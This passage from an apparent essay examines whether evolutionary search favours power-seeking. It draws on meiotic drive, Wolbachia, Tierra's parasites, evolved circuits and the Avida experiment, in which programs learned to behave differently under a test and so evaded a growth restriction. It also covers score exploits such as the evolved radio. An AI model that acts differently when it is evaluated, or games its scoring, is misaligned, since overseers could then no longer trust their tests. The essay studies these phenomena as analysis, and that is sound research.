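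Such elements mostly work in one of two ways, according to *The evolutionary genomics of meiotic drive* (Presgraves, Dawe and colleagues, 2026). Transposable elements insert copies of themselves elsewhere in the genome, and meiotic drivers disable or outcompete the eggs, sperm or spores that lack them.

### The t haplotype in mice

The t haplotype is a variant of a large part of chromosome 17 in house mice. A male with one t chromosome and one ordinary chromosome makes equal numbers of sperm carrying each, but 90 to 100% of his offspring inherit the t chromosome.

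The t chromosome works like a poison with an antidote. Several of its genes are active early in sperm production, which probably lets their products affect sperm with and without t. These products disturb an enzyme that controls the sperm's tail. *Bypassing Mendel's First Law* describes how the ordinary sperm then beat more vigorously than usual but make no progress. The t chromosome also has its own version of the enzyme, which stays inside the sperm that carry t and partly restores their swimming. The genes for the poison and antidote stay together because long stretches of the chromosome are reversed, which prevents it from exchanging pieces with its ordinary partner.

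Embryos with two copies of t usually die, and this limits its spread. Let h be the share of adults that carry one copy, and τ the share of a carrier male's working sperm that contain t. If mice mate at random, the share of carriers in the next generation is

h′ = (h/2 + τh − τh²) / (1 − τh²/2)

The numerator counts embryos with one copy, and the denominator removes those that die. Carriers stop increasing when h′ = h, which gives

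h = 1 − √(1/τ − 1)

With fair transmission (τ = 0.5), h is zero and t disappears. With τ = 0.9, two thirds of adults carry t, and a fifth of all embryos die of it.

Wild mice carry it much less often than that. In *Polyandry and the Decrease of a Selfish Genetic Element*, Manser, Lindholm and colleagues (2011) followed a free-living population in a barn near Zurich for five and a half years and sampled 2,177 pups. The t type fell from 24% to about 4.5% of chromosomes, even though male carriers passed it on 90% of the time and female carriers outlived non-carriers.

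The most likely explanation is that many females mate with more than one male. In a carrier, t disables nearly half the sperm, which helps t against the other sperm in the same male but puts him at a disadvantage against another male. Manser and colleagues calculated that low sperm numbers alone would not explain the decline, so the carriers' remaining sperm must also compete badly. In laboratory litters with two fathers, the carrier sired only 19% of the young, but there were just four such litters.

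### P elements and a chromosome that destroys its companions

The P element is a transposable element about 2,900 letters of DNA long. A fly with one copy passes it to half its offspring. If the fly has copies on three separate chromosomes, seven eighths of its offspring inherit at least one.

This advantage can carry an element through a species within decades. *On the origin of the P-element invasion in Drosophila simulans* (Wierzbicki, Pianezza and colleagues, 2025) recounts that strains of the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster* from around 1950 have no P elements, while most strains from around 1980 do. The P element probably came from another fly species in the Americas. It spread even faster through the related species *D. simulans*, although it can make some flies sterile. *Hybrid Dysgenesis in Drosophila simulans Associated with a Rapid Invasion* found the first trace in samples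 from 2006 and P elements in nearly every line from 2013 onwards.

Wierzbicki and colleagues started the process again by injecting P elements into flies from old, uninfected strains. The number of copies rose for 20 to 30 generations and then levelled off, at about 20 per genome in *D. melanogaster* and 10 to 15 in *D. simulans*. Flies have a defence that uses small RNA molecules to silence such elements. The experiment tested two versions of the P element in each species. In one of the four combinations, the version that had spread through wild *D. simulans* died out within a few generations in laboratory flies of that species. They add that attempts to start an invasion often fail for unclear reasons.

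The jewel wasp *Nasonia vitripennis* has a more extreme case, a small extra chromosome called paternal sex ratio, or PSR. In these wasps, fertilised eggs normally become females and unfertilised eggs become males. *Ability of a selfish B chromosome to evade genome elimination* (Lee, Seo and colleagues, 2023) describes how PSR arrives in the sperm and causes the loss of every other chromosome from the father during the embryo's first cell division. PSR itself survives and joins the mother's chromosomes. The embryo now has only one set of chromosomes, so it develops into a male that can transmit PSR again (Aldrich and Ferree, 2017, *Genome Silencing and Elimination*). In every generation, PSR destroys the chromosomes it travelled with. If every male carried it, no females would be born and the population would die out.

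These cases support the possibility claim better than the mitochondria in bread mould, because biologists have worked out much of how they happen. As with the mitochondria, though, nothing involved has a goal, and control is nearly part of what is being selected for.

### Parasites that change their hosts

*Wolbachia* are bacteria that live inside the cells of up to 40% of arthropod species, which include insects, spiders and crustaceans. Only mothers pass them on, through their eggs. In some hosts the bacteria kill males or turn them into females. More often they cause cytoplasmic incompatibility, in which many of the embryos die when an infected male mates with an uninfected female. Infected females can mate with either kind of male without this loss, so they have an advantage even though the bacteria do nothing to help them.

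Suppose that infected females lay a fraction F fewer eggs, and that uninfected females lose a fraction H of their eggs after mating with an infected male. If a share p of males is infected, infected females produce 1 − F offspring for every 1 − Hp that uninfected females produce. The infection therefore spreads only when

p > F/H

If a *Wolbachia* infection reduces the number of eggs a female lays by 10%, and incompatibility kills half the eggs that uninfected females produce with infected males, the infection declines when fewer than 20% of males have it and spreads when more do. The threshold is higher if infected mothers fail to pass the bacteria to some of their eggs. *Rapid Sequential Spread of Two Wolbachia Variants in Drosophila simulans* (Kriesner, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2013) reports that biologists used this reasoning to explain how one variant moved north through Californian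 *D. simulans* in the late 1980s and early 1990s. With the same power over the host's offspring, the bacteria therefore take over or die out depending on how common they already are.

The Californian infection then became less harmful. Infected females at first laid fewer eggs than uninfected ones, but *From Parasite to Mutualist* reports that less than 20 years later they laid more, at least in the laboratory. The bacteria pass only from mother to offspring, so a variant that helps the mother also spreads itself.

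Other parasites have to get from one host to another. *Toxoplasma gondii*, a single-celled parasite, needs to reach a cat to complete its life cycle, and it does so when a cat eats an infected mouse (Hafer-Hahmann, 2026, *The Evolution and Ecology of Host Manipulation in Helminth Parasites*). Infected mice are drawn to the smell of cat urine, a change in behaviour that biologists call host manipulation. The parasite has no brain and can't plan the mouse's death. The behaviour can evolve simply because parasites leave more descendants when cats catch the mice they live in.

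### What lineages gain by losing abilities

A virus has no mind, yet it enters a cell and takes control of the cell's machinery to make more viruses. Mills, Peterson and Spiegelman (1967) showed how quickly a virus can lose this ability. In *An Extracellular Darwinian Experiment with a Self-Duplicating Nucleic Acid Molecule*, they asked what would happen to viral RNA if it had to do nothing except multiply as fast as possible.

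Researchers put RNA from Qβ, a virus that infects bacteria, into a tube with a copying enzyme and the building blocks of RNA, as in the experiments Lewontin reported. After 20 minutes they moved a small sample to a fresh tube, and they repeated this 74 times. They gradually cut the copying time to five minutes, so that only the molecules copied fastest had many copies in the next sample. Shorter molecules take less time to copy, so losing unneeded RNA was an advantage.

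The tubes produced no more infectious RNA after the fourth transfer. By the 74th, the molecule had lost 83% of its length. The enzyme was then making RNA 2.6 times as fast by weight. Since each molecule was 17% of the original size, it was making molecules about 15 times as fast (2.6/0.17). *Constructive Approaches for Understanding the Origin of Self-Replication and Evolution* adds that the final RNA had lost all three of its original genes but kept the sequence the enzyme recognises.

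The lost genes were useless in a tube where the experimenters provided the enzyme and there was no cell to infect. *Emergence and diversification of a host-parasite RNA ecosystem through Darwinian evolution* describes a later system in which some of the RNA had to carry the gene for the copying enzyme. Parasitic RNAs without a working copy of the gene arose spontaneously and used the enzyme the others supplied, and both kinds diversified. So whether selection for copying strips a molecule down to a fragment depends a lot on what its surroundings provide.

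The genomes of some free-living organisms have shrunk too. *Prochlorococcus*, the most abundant photosynthetic organism in the ocean, lost many genes early in its history. According to the theory of genome streamlining, this was an adaptation to water with few nutrients. A smaller genome takes less material to build and allows a smaller cell, which absorbs nutrients and light more efficiently for its size. *Accelerated evolution associated with genome reduction in a free-living prokaryote* supports this explanation, but notes that the lineage became less versatile and less competitive in changing conditions.

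Zhang, Hellweger and Luo (2024), in *Genome reduction occurred in early Prochlorococcus*, think the genes disappeared mainly by chance. In a small population, harmful mutations can spread by luck, a process called genetic drift. The shrunken *Prochlorococcus* genomes show an unusual number of old mutations that replaced one building block of a protein with a chemically very different one. Such mutations tend to be harmful, and in a large population selection removes most of them. In their simulations, an excess appeared only when the effective population, roughly the number of cells that contribute to later generations, fell to around 10,000 to 100,000 or lower. They suggest that the population shrank this much when ice covered most of the Earth and the survivors lived in a few isolated refuges.

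*Strong Genome-Wide Selection Early in the Evolution of Prochlorococcus* reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that selection against harmful mutations was strong during the same period and that most of the lost genes had mattered little. The dispute affects how much we can learn about search from *Prochlorococcus*. If selection removed the genes, a search favoured having fewer abilities, but if drift removed them, the loss happened by chance and is not evidence against the claim that search produces power-seeking.

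*Prochlorococcus* now relies on other microbes for some functions it has lost. *Evolution of small prokaryotic genomes* describes the Black Queen hypothesis, which explains how such dependence could evolve. If some cells make an enzyme that removes a poison from the surrounding water, a neighbour can save energy by losing the gene for that enzyme, like the cheaters in the gelatin experiment. Once too few cells make the enzyme, losing the gene is no longer an advantage.

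Bacteria that live inside insects have gone furthest in losing genes. Michalik, Franco and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent extreme reductive evolution in ancient planthopper symbioses*, studied *Vidania*, which has lived in sap-feeding insects called planthoppers for about 263 million years. They found no gene that it had gained in that time. In two separate branches of the planthopper family tree, its genome shrank from roughly 150,000 DNA letters to just over 50,000, the smallest known in any bacterium. Each of these two strains makes one essential amino acid for the insect, while their common ancestor had genes for making seven. In return, *Vidania* gets a place to live and passage to the insect's offspring. But it is hard to say how much it benefited from losing genes, because biologists usually attribute much of the gene loss in such bacteria to genetic drift.

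An organism can lose genes and keep its control over others. *Genome reduction as the dominant mode of evolution* notes that the genomes of most parasites and symbionts have shrunk overall, but that some of these organisms have multiplied their genes for proteins that act on the host. A parasite can therefore become better at exploiting its host while becoming nearly helpless outside it.

Birds have often lost the ability to fly on islands, where there may be few predators to escape. Flight muscles use a lot of energy. *Convergent morphological responses to loss of flight in rails* reports that island birds tend to have smaller flight muscles and put more growth into their legs, even where they can still fly, and that some flightless birds use less energy at rest than their flying relatives. The saved energy may go into reproduction. *Convergent genomic signatures of flight loss in birds*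 compared 226 flightless or weakly flying species with 2,036 flying ones and found that the first group lays more eggs at a time on average. That comparison includes birds that don't live on islands and counts landfowl such as pheasants as weak fliers, so some of the difference may be unrelated to losing flight.

### Whether power has risen over the history of life

The palaeobiologist Geerat Vermeij thinks that gains outweigh losses in the long run. His book *The Evolution of Power* interprets the history of life as a history of power. UC Davis quotes his definition of power as "energy taken up or spent per unit of time". More powerful organisms are better at passing on their genes, according to Publishers Weekly's summary of the book. One of the book's examples is the Pacific salmon, whose body is 60% swimming muscle. The publisher, Princeton University Press, describes the human economy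 as the first monopoly of a single species over the biosphere, and as a continuation of trends that go back to the beginning of life.

This is power in the physicist's sense, which Odum thought selection maximised. It overlaps with control but isn't the same thing. A salmon uses a great deal of energy to swim upstream without disabling any rival, whereas PSR uses almost none and eliminates half a genome. Humans are also a poor example of power without wanting, since they want many things.

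The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould had another explanation for apparent progress, though he was writing about complexity, not energy. Life began about as simple as it could be, so random change had much more room to increase complexity than to reduce it. Gould compared this to a drunkard who staggers at random beside a wall and can only drift away from it.

Suppose 16 lineages start at complexity 1, the lowest possible level. At each step, half the lineages at every level move up by one and half move down, except that those at level 1 stay there if they would have moved down. After four steps, the expected numbers are:

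| Complexity | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lineages | 6 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

The average complexity has risen from 1 to about 2.2 and the maximum from 1 to 5, although the only upward bias came from the wall, which stops lineages from falling below the simplest level. That level is still the most common. Someone who followed only the most complex lineage at each step would see steady progress, and Gould thought many accounts of evolution had made this mistake.

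The biologist Daniel McShea called trends like this passive, and contrasted them with driven trends, in which lineages are generally more likely to go up than down. Moya, Oliver and colleagues (2020), in *Driven progressive evolution of genome sequence complexity in Cyanobacteria*, explain three ways of telling them apart:

- The minimum test asks whether the simplest members of a group have become more complex too. In a passive trend, some lineages stay near the wall, so the minimum hardly moves.
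- The ancestor–descendant test counts how often descendants are more complex than their ancestors. Away from the wall, a passive trend should produce about as many decreases as increases.
- The subclade test looks at a smaller group of related species that lies far from the wall. If the trend is driven, its members should show the same lopsided spread as the whole group. If it is passive, they should spread about evenly in both directions.

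Moya and colleagues applied the tests to the genomes of 91 cyanobacteria, the large group that includes *Prochlorococcus*. They used several measures of how much the DNA sequence varies along its length. In the ancestor–descendant test, one measure had risen in 36 cases and fallen in 2, which is strong evidence of a driven trend. A closely related measure had risen in 15 cases and fallen in 15. Some genomes scored below the oldest branch on every measure, and they could not use one form of the subclade test. Moya and colleagues concluded that the trend was driven, but someone using a different measure could have concluded otherwise.

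The evidence from animals is also mixed. *Body Size Evolution in Extant Oryzomyini Rodents* cites a study of North American fossil mammals which found that species were on average 9% larger than their ancestors, as one would expect from a driven trend. *Stepwise shifts underlie evolutionary trends in morphological complexity* found that the backbones of mammals and their extinct relatives became more complex in a few separate shifts, and rejected both Gould's random walk and a steady long-term drive. *Approaches to Macroevolution* points out that an upward trend can also arise without selection favouring larger or more complex individuals, if larger or more complex species split more often or die out less often than others.

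None of these tests measured energy use, so they don't settle whether Vermeij is right. Even a passive trend gives some reason for concern. In the example with 16 lineages, the top lineage reached level 5 without any push upward, and if one very powerful lineage can affect all the others, the maximum may matter more than the average. But a passive trend doesn't support the claim that search favours power, because the rise comes from random variation and a lower limit.

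### Which cases biologists notice

Research on host manipulation gives some idea of how selective reporting can distort the evidence. Hafer-Hahmann combined 207 studies of parasitic worms that have to be eaten along with their host to reach the next host. Worms that were ready to move on changed their hosts by about 0.7 standard deviations, a fairly large effect, in ways that probably made the hosts easier to catch. Immature worms die if a predator eats the host too soon, so theory predicts that they should make the host harder to catch. On average, they had no clear effect in either direction.

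Hafer-Hahmann also found strong signs of publication bias. Less precise studies of mature worms tended to report larger effects, as would happen if small studies with weak results often went unpublished. Adjusting for this bias did not remove the effect of mature worms. But biologists probably choose to study the most dramatic parasites, and no adjustment can correct for species that nobody has examined. The analysis also counted any change that plausibly helped the parasite get eaten, so it may include side effects of illness.

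For selfish genes, the bias runs in both directions. Presgraves and colleagues warn that the best-known drivers may not be representative, because biologists found them through conspicuous signs such as families with far too many daughters. A driver is easy to miss if it is weak, if other genes suppress it, or if it has already spread to every member of the species. They therefore expect drivers to be more common than biologists have supposed. So nobody yet knows what fraction of genes, or of parasites, gain control of anything, and the tendency claim depends on that kind of figure.

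Even a complete count would not test the claim that search alone produces power-seeking. The t haplotype, *Wolbachia* and Spiegelman's RNA all persisted by leaving copies, and natural history has no comparison group of lineages that selection kept for some other reason. They differed in the obstacles to being copied. The t haplotype had to compete with rival sperm to reach the egg, so disabling them helped it spread. Spiegelman's RNA faced no such obstacle to reaching the enzyme that copied it, and it lost the genes that had once let it take over a cell.

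## Self-copying programs given no task

Researchers can rerun the evolution of self-copying computer programs with one condition changed, which they can't do with the evolution of *Wolbachia*. They have built simulated worlds in which such programs compete for memory and processor time. In the simplest of these worlds, the programs have no task, so selection depends on how successfully they copy themselves, as in nature.

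### Tierra

The best-known of these worlds is Tierra, which the ecologist Thomas Ray (1991) described in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*. Tierra is a simulated computer whose memory usually held 60,000 instructions. Ray started each run with one handwritten program, the ancestor, which was 80 instructions long and could do nothing except copy itself. It did this in four steps:

1. It found the patterns that marked its beginning and end, and subtracted one position from the other to get its length.
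2. It requested a block of free memory of that length.
3. It called its copy routine, which copied the program into the new block one instruction at a time.
4. It divided. The copy received its own simulated processor and began the same steps.

The ancestor took 839 processor steps to make its first copy and 813 to make each later one. After about 400,000 steps, roughly 375 programs filled most of the memory.

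A program in Tierra could read and run code anywhere, but it could write only in its own block and in the block where it was building a copy. The programs took turns using the processor, and Ray could set how the length of a turn depended on the length of the program. When memory was about 80% full, a part of the system called the reaper deleted programs from the top of a queue. New programs joined at the bottom and errors moved a program up, so the reaper mostly removed programs that were old or faulty.

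Tierra also flipped bits at random, about one for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied, and less often in code that was not being copied. Most such changes would break ordinary software. Ray made Tierra's programs sturdier by having them find code by pattern instead of by exact address. For example, the copy routine began with the pattern 1100. To use it, a program called for the matching pattern, and the system searched outwards through memory for the nearest instance, usually up to 200 to 400 instructions away.

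### From parasites to cheaters

A single flipped bit could change the mark on the copy routine from 1100 to 1110, which marked the end of a program. A program born with this change calculated its length as 45 and copied only its first 45 instructions, leaving out the copy routine. Its offspring could not copy itself alone. But when the offspring called for a copy routine, the search could find one in a neighbouring program, and the offspring then ran that routine on its own processor.

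Ray called these programs parasites. They usually appeared within the first few million instructions of a run. Ray explained in *parasites* (1996) that they copied themselves almost twice as fast as their hosts because they had only about half as much code to copy. They competed with their hosts for space but did them no direct harm. When hosts became rare, the parasites' calls failed, and these errors moved the parasites up the reaper's queue until they died. The hosts then recovered, and the cycle repeated.

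Ray found several further types:

| Type | Length in instructions | How it copied itself |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ancestor | 80 | With its own copy routine |
| First parasite | 45 | With a neighbour's copy routine |
| Resistant host | 79 | With its own routine, while the first parasite died out around it |
| Later parasite | 51 | With the resistant host's routine |
| Hyper-parasite | 80 | With its own routine, and also with the processors of parasites |
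| Social type | 61 | Only when a similar program lay just before it in memory |
| Cheater | 27 | By capturing processors that passed between social programs |

Resistance often worked for long periods. Ray tested 15 closely related parasites of length 51 against a resistant host, and only one could invade.

The hyper-parasite differed from the ancestor by 19 instructions. When a parasite ran the hyper-parasite's copy routine, the routine jumped to other code in the hyper-parasite instead of returning control to the parasite. This code loaded the hyper-parasite's position and length into the parasite's processor, which from then on copied the hyper-parasite. Parasites went extinct as a result.

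The hyper-parasite is a clear control-seeking outcome, since it gained a rival's processor and eliminated the rival. Ray wrote that it "effectively seizes the instruction pointer", but explaining this takes only a jump where the ancestor had a return, and a few instructions that reload some numbers. Programs with these changes left more copies when parasites were around. The parasite is a weaker example, because it lost an ability, much as Spiegelman's RNA did, and took nothing from its host.

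Once the parasites had gone, the remaining programs were closely related, a condition that favours cooperation under Hamilton's rule. The social programs saved space by shortening their marks, and depended on similar neighbours to pass their processors back to the right place. Cheaters only 27 instructions long then spread by sitting between two social programs and capturing the processor as it passed.

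All this exploitation depended on Ray's decision to let programs run each other's code. If each program could have run only its own code, parasites would have left no offspring, because they had no copy routine, and other programs would have had no parasites' processors to capture.

### Runs that favoured short, fast copiers

Tierra did not always produce such a varied community. For *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms*, Ray ran it for 500 million instructions at each of eight mutation rates. When half or all of the programs mutated in each generation, the population often died out. When one in four mutated, the programs became shorter and faster than at any lower rate. Ray repeated the one-in-four run, changing only the random numbers. The programs shrank to a limit that varied between runs, such as 22, 27 or 30 instructions. The 22-instruction program needed 146 processor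 steps to copy itself, compared with the ancestor's 839.

Parasites and other exploiters were more varied and lasted longer when mutation affected one program in eight or sixteen. The ancestor and selection criterion were the same, so the mutation rate influenced whether evolution mainly produced ways of exploiting other programs or mainly improved copying. This was a difference of degree, since Ray did not report that parasites were absent from the runs with the fastest copiers.

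Whether evolution favoured occupying more memory also depended a lot on how Ray chose to share processor time. If every program got a turn of the same length, selection favoured short programs, which could finish a copy in fewer turns. If long programs got more time per instruction, programs usually grew to several hundred instructions, and in one run they passed 23,000. Under a neutral rule, which gave all programs the same time per instruction, they stayed near their original length for between 178 million and 1.44 billion executed instructions, then abruptly gave way to programs 400 to 800 instructions long.

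A short program could still gain resources. After a run of 15 billion instructions, Ray examined a 36-instruction program that had evolved a way to double its share of the processor. It also saved time by copying three instructions on each pass through its copying loop.

### Ofria's test and the programs that stopped copying

Avida, a later world of self-copying programs, also starts from a handwritten ancestor. Each program has a private memory and gets more processor time for performing certain calculations. People choose which calculations to reward, but a program still has to copy itself to persist. *Host-Symbiont Coevolution in Digital and Microbial Systems* (Zaman, 2014) describes how hosts and parasites in Avida became a diverse community as they evolved against each other.

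Charles Ofria, one of Avida's developers, got a more surprising result in another experiment. Lehman, Clune and colleagues describe it in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, a collection of anecdotes from researchers in the field. Ofria was studying how programs evolve when mutations are frequent. Such programs can improve by doing rewarded calculations, which lets them copy faster, or by becoming less vulnerable to harmful mutations. Ofria wanted to study only the second effect, so he tried to prevent any increase in copying speed.

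Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused and measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment. If the mutant copied faster than its parent, the system deleted it. Otherwise, the mutant stayed in the population. Copying rates stayed constant at first, as Ofria expected, but then began to rise.

The test environment always supplied the same input numbers, and programs had evolved that stopped copying when they received them. These programs appeared not to copy at all in the test, so the system kept them, and they copied quickly once back in the population.

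Ofria's rule removed mutants that copied themselves faster than their parents in the test, but programs that copied faster in the population still outcompeted others. Suppose a parent makes 10 copies in a given time in both the test and the population. A mutant that makes 12 in both gets deleted, but one that makes 12 in the population and none in the test survives and spreads.

This could have happened in two steps. A mutation that stops a program from copying itself on the test's inputs would pass the test, and it would do little harm in the population if those inputs were rare there. Any later mutation that speeds up copying would also pass, because the program would still make no copies in the test. The program only has to respond to certain numbers, without any idea of what a test is or what happens to programs that fail one.

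Ofria next tested programs on the same random mix of inputs they received in the population. This helped, but copying rates still rose because some programs evolved to do the rewarded calculations only some of the time. A program that did them half the time had a 50% chance of appearing slow during its test. If it survived, it and its descendants could then benefit from the extra speed, since descendants were tested again only if they mutated. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each line of descent and deleting any program that would have copied faster than its ancestors.

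Unlike Tierra's parasites, the programs got around a rule that a person had added to restrain their spread, though they did not disable it. But copying success still determined which programs became common, and the rule was meant to prevent faster copying. The case is good evidence that selection can produce programs that exploit differences between a test and the conditions outside it. It is weak evidence of how often this happens, because Lehman and colleagues were collecting surprising cases.

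### Copiers that arise from random code

Tierra and Avida begin with a hand-written program that copies itself. Others have asked whether self-copying programs can arise without anyone writing one. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) notes that the computer scientist John Koza had found some by random search. In *Computational Life* (2024), Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues started with 131,072 strings of 64 random bytes each. In each round, they joined the strings in random pairs, ran each pair as a single program, and then separated the halves. The programming language had ten instructions, and programs could rewrite themselves and their partners as they ran. The number of strings never changed, so a program could spread only by overwriting others.

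Agüera y Arcas and colleagues did 1,000 runs with random mutation, and self-copying programs took over within 16,000 rounds in 40% of them. Takeover was about as common without mutation, and happened in roughly half the runs when the researchers also fixed the order of pairings. But in 1,000 runs of 128 rounds each, only three had a takeover. When the researchers added one handwritten copier to the random strings, it took over within 128 rounds about 22% of the time. A lone copier is vulnerable because half the time it is second in its pair, where the first program may overwrite it.

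The result depended heavily on the language:

- In a version of the language Forth, one instruction of a single byte can copy itself, and copiers took over almost every run within 1,000 rounds.
- Programs for the Z80, a real computer chip, went through several takeovers, and those that used the chip's memory-copying instructions eventually replaced earlier types.
- In SUBLEQ, a language with a single instruction, no copier appeared even after billions of executions. The shortest one the researchers could write was 60 bytes, or 25 in a modified version. Yet copiers often took over quickly when the researchers put one in.

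Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that copiers arose mainly because programs modified themselves and each other, and less because of random starting code and mutation. Members of the same Google team later revised this conclusion. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, point out that the 2024 work recognised copiers only after they had taken over. The team had since built a detector that runs a program next to random bytes, then does the same with each successive copy for five generations. A program counts as a copier if at least 48 of its 64 bytes reproduce reliably.

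The detector let them compare the original system with simply drawing random strings:

| Source of the programs | Average number tested before the first copier |
| --- | --- |
| Programs running in pairs | 5 million |
| Random strings, all bytes equally likely | 29 million |
| Random strings, bytes as common as in what paired programs wrote shortly before a takeover | 1.7 million |
| Random strings, each byte equally likely to be an instruction or not | 450,000 |

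Running programs in pairs was about six times as effective as random sampling at finding copiers, but sampling from a better mix of bytes was about eleven times as effective. Changing a small share of the bytes at a time was also faster than running pairs, provided the mix was good enough. Knierim and colleagues concluded that interaction between programs is not an unusually powerful way to find copiers. But a copier needs interaction to take over, since strings that only mutate separately never overwrite each other.

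This weakens the result as evidence for the claim about search. The first copier can appear by luck, before selection has any copies to favour. Once it exists, spreading is almost the same as taking over, because each new copy destroys whatever it replaces.

### Core War

In Core War, a game from 1984, seizing territory is part of the rules. Players write programs called warriors, which share a circular memory, typically of 8,000 cells. A warrior can overwrite any cell, and it wins by making its opponents crash until it is the last one running.

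Attempts to evolve this kind of code go back to Coreworld, around 1990. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues recount that copiers only two instructions long often took over. But when the experimenters added a longer working copier, it did not spread and eventually died out because of copying errors.

In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) used a language model to write and modify warriors. In each round, they evolved a new warrior against the winners of earlier rounds. Their fitness function spreads a fixed number of points evenly over the battle, and the warriors still running at each moment split that moment's points equally. If two warriors both survive to the end, each gets 1 point. If one crashes the other halfway through, the survivor gets 1.5 points and the other gets 0.5. Because the score directly rewards surviving and eliminating rivals, warriors that do both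 are not evidence that search produces such behaviour under other criteria.

The experiment does give some evidence about which forms of power help. The best warriors tended to run many threads, meaning many parts of the program at once. Extra threads make a warrior harder to kill, because an opponent has to stop all of them. They don't give it more processor time, because a warrior gets one processor step per turn however many threads it has. These warriors used relatively little memory, and using a lot of it helped mainly when a warrior had few threads.

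Kumar and colleagues ran the process 96 times, starting from different human-written warriors. Over the rounds, the evolved warriors beat or tied with more of the human-written opponents they had never faced. Their behaviour also became more alike across runs, although their code did not. This convergence was weak and was visible only when the researchers combined many runs. All 96 runs used the same scoring rule, so the similarity is not evidence of instrumental convergence.

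### What self-copying programs add to biology

Biologists usually have to infer how a takeover began among living things, but Agüera y Arcas and colleagues labeled every byte in one run and traced the first copier to round 2,355. That copier could not handle zeros in the code. Zeros then spread, and later a different family of copiers took over. Discover (2005) quotes the biologist Richard Lenski as saying that with Avida, "In an hour I can gather more information" than his team had gained from years of work on bacteria. Lenski's bacteria and their digital counterparts both evolved in sudden jumps separated by long periods of little change.

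Researchers can also repeat these experiments, which they can't do with natural history. They can count failures, such as the 60% of runs in which no copier took over, and compare Tierra populations that started from the same ancestor and differed only in their mutation rate.

However, the selection criterion is the same as in biology, and programs in Tierra need memory and processor time to copy themselves just as yeast needs sugar. The hyper-parasite is still better evidence for the possibility claim than the copiers that arose from random code, because a Tierra program could reproduce using memory freed by the reaper, without attacking anything. But it can't show that power helps a program do well at anything other than copying itself.

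Ray noted that all his work had been on "wild" programs that did nothing useful. He proposed inserting pieces of practical software into them and giving each program processor time according to how well its piece worked. A program's success at copying itself would then depend partly on a task that a person had chosen.

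## Genetic algorithms given a task by an engineer

Ray wanted self-copying programs to also do some useful work. An ordinary genetic algorithm copies candidates by score alone instead of letting them copy themselves, so a candidate that accumulates memory or disables its neighbours gets more offspring only if doing so raises its score.

Engineered cases are better evidence than biology on whether search itself produces power-seeking. Critics such as Boudry already accept that takeovers happen in nature, but they would find it harder to explain if a circuit selected for telling two sounds apart disabled its rivals.

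### Circuits evolved on physical hardware

*An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes the first experiment to evolve a circuit directly on a reconfigurable chip, a grid of small logic cells that software can connect in different ways. The circuit had to tell apart two tones, square waves of 1 and 10 kilohertz, by producing a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other, which many people thought was impossible. It had no clock to time the waves and only 100 cells, each of which responds within a few nanoseconds, while the waves last about 100,000 times as long.

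Each candidate was a string of 1,800 bits that set the wiring. The program loaded 50 candidates onto the chip one at a time, played each of them five half-second bursts of each tone in random order, and measured the output. If Vₜ is the output voltage added up over burst t, the score was

F = (1/10) × | k₁ × (sum of Vₜ over the 1 kHz bursts) − k₂ × (sum of Vₜ over the 10 kHz bursts) |

A circuit scores well if its average output differs between the tones, whichever tone gets the higher voltage. When k₁ and k₂ were equal, circuits that passed the input straight to the output earned a small score because frequency slightly affected the measurement. The population got stuck on these circuits, so Thompson adjusted the two constants until such circuits scored zero.

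After 220 generations, the best circuit was still mostly copying its input. By about generation 4,100 it did the task without visible faults. Thompson then held cells at fixed values to find out which ones mattered, and only 32 of the 100 did. Some of those 32 had no wired path to the output. They probably affected their neighbours through the power supply or by electromagnetic coupling. The circuit worked across the 10-degree temperature range in which it had evolved but became less reliable outside it. Its fitness fell by about 7% when Thompson moved it to another part of the chip.

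The circuit did what Thompson wanted, so it is neither a score exploit nor a case of control-seeking. But it shows that blind search can use physical effects that engineers normally design around.

Bird and Layzell, in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, describe a search that used an effect from outside the circuit. Layzell was trying to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal, with ten transistors and a target frequency of 25 kilohertz. Networks of transistors almost never oscillate by chance. To give the search somewhere to start, Layzell also rewarded the strength of the output, even if the output was only noise. For frequencies above 60 hertz, the score was

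a + k × (f_min / f_max) × (f_target − |f_target − f|)

Here a is the strength of the output, k is a constant, and f is the average of 20 frequency readings taken over 2 milliseconds. The ratio of the lowest reading to the highest rewards a steady frequency. At or below 60 hertz, the score was just a.

A perfect 25-kilohertz oscillator earns 25,000k in addition to a. If another circuit's readings average 20 kilohertz and the lowest is 90% of the highest, it earns 0.9 × 20,000k, which is 72% of 25,000k.

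Ten of the 20 runs produced true oscillators. But some circuits with high scores did not oscillate stably when Bird and Layzell examined them with an oscilloscope. These circuits seem to have amplified radio signals from nearby computers, which were steady enough over 2 milliseconds to earn a good score. The circuit board's metal tracks acted as an aerial.

The radio is a score exploit, because the circuit amplified a signal when it was supposed to generate one. The signal came from nearby computers, which lost nothing when the circuit used it. Other circuits came to depend on laboratory equipment. Some stopped working if the oscilloscope was unplugged, because it had given them a path to ground, and some stopped when a soldering iron on a nearby bench was disconnected from the mains. Using outside resources made these circuits easier to switch off by accident, so it didn't help them keep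 running.

### Simulated creatures and a video game

Several of the best-known cases come from simulated worlds, and Lehman and colleagues collected first-hand accounts of them. In 1994 Karl Sims evolved creatures made of connected blocks and scored their movement on land by their average speed over ten simulated seconds. They evolved tall, rigid bodies that gained speed by falling over. Sims stopped this by letting each creature settle before he measured its speed.

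Peter Krcah later evolved creatures to jump and scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Most were about 15 centimetres tall and jumped about 7 centimetres, but some were motionless towers. Krcah then changed the score to the height reached by the block that started lowest. Some creatures evolved a heavy head on a long pole. They toppled over and swung the foot of the pole into the air, which scored nearly ten times as high as jumping.

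Other creatures gained energy from errors in the simulated physics. Sims's simulator worked out movement in small time steps and treated speeds and forces as constant within each step. If a body part swings back and forth like a weight on a spring, this method multiplies its energy at every step by

1 + (ωΔt)²

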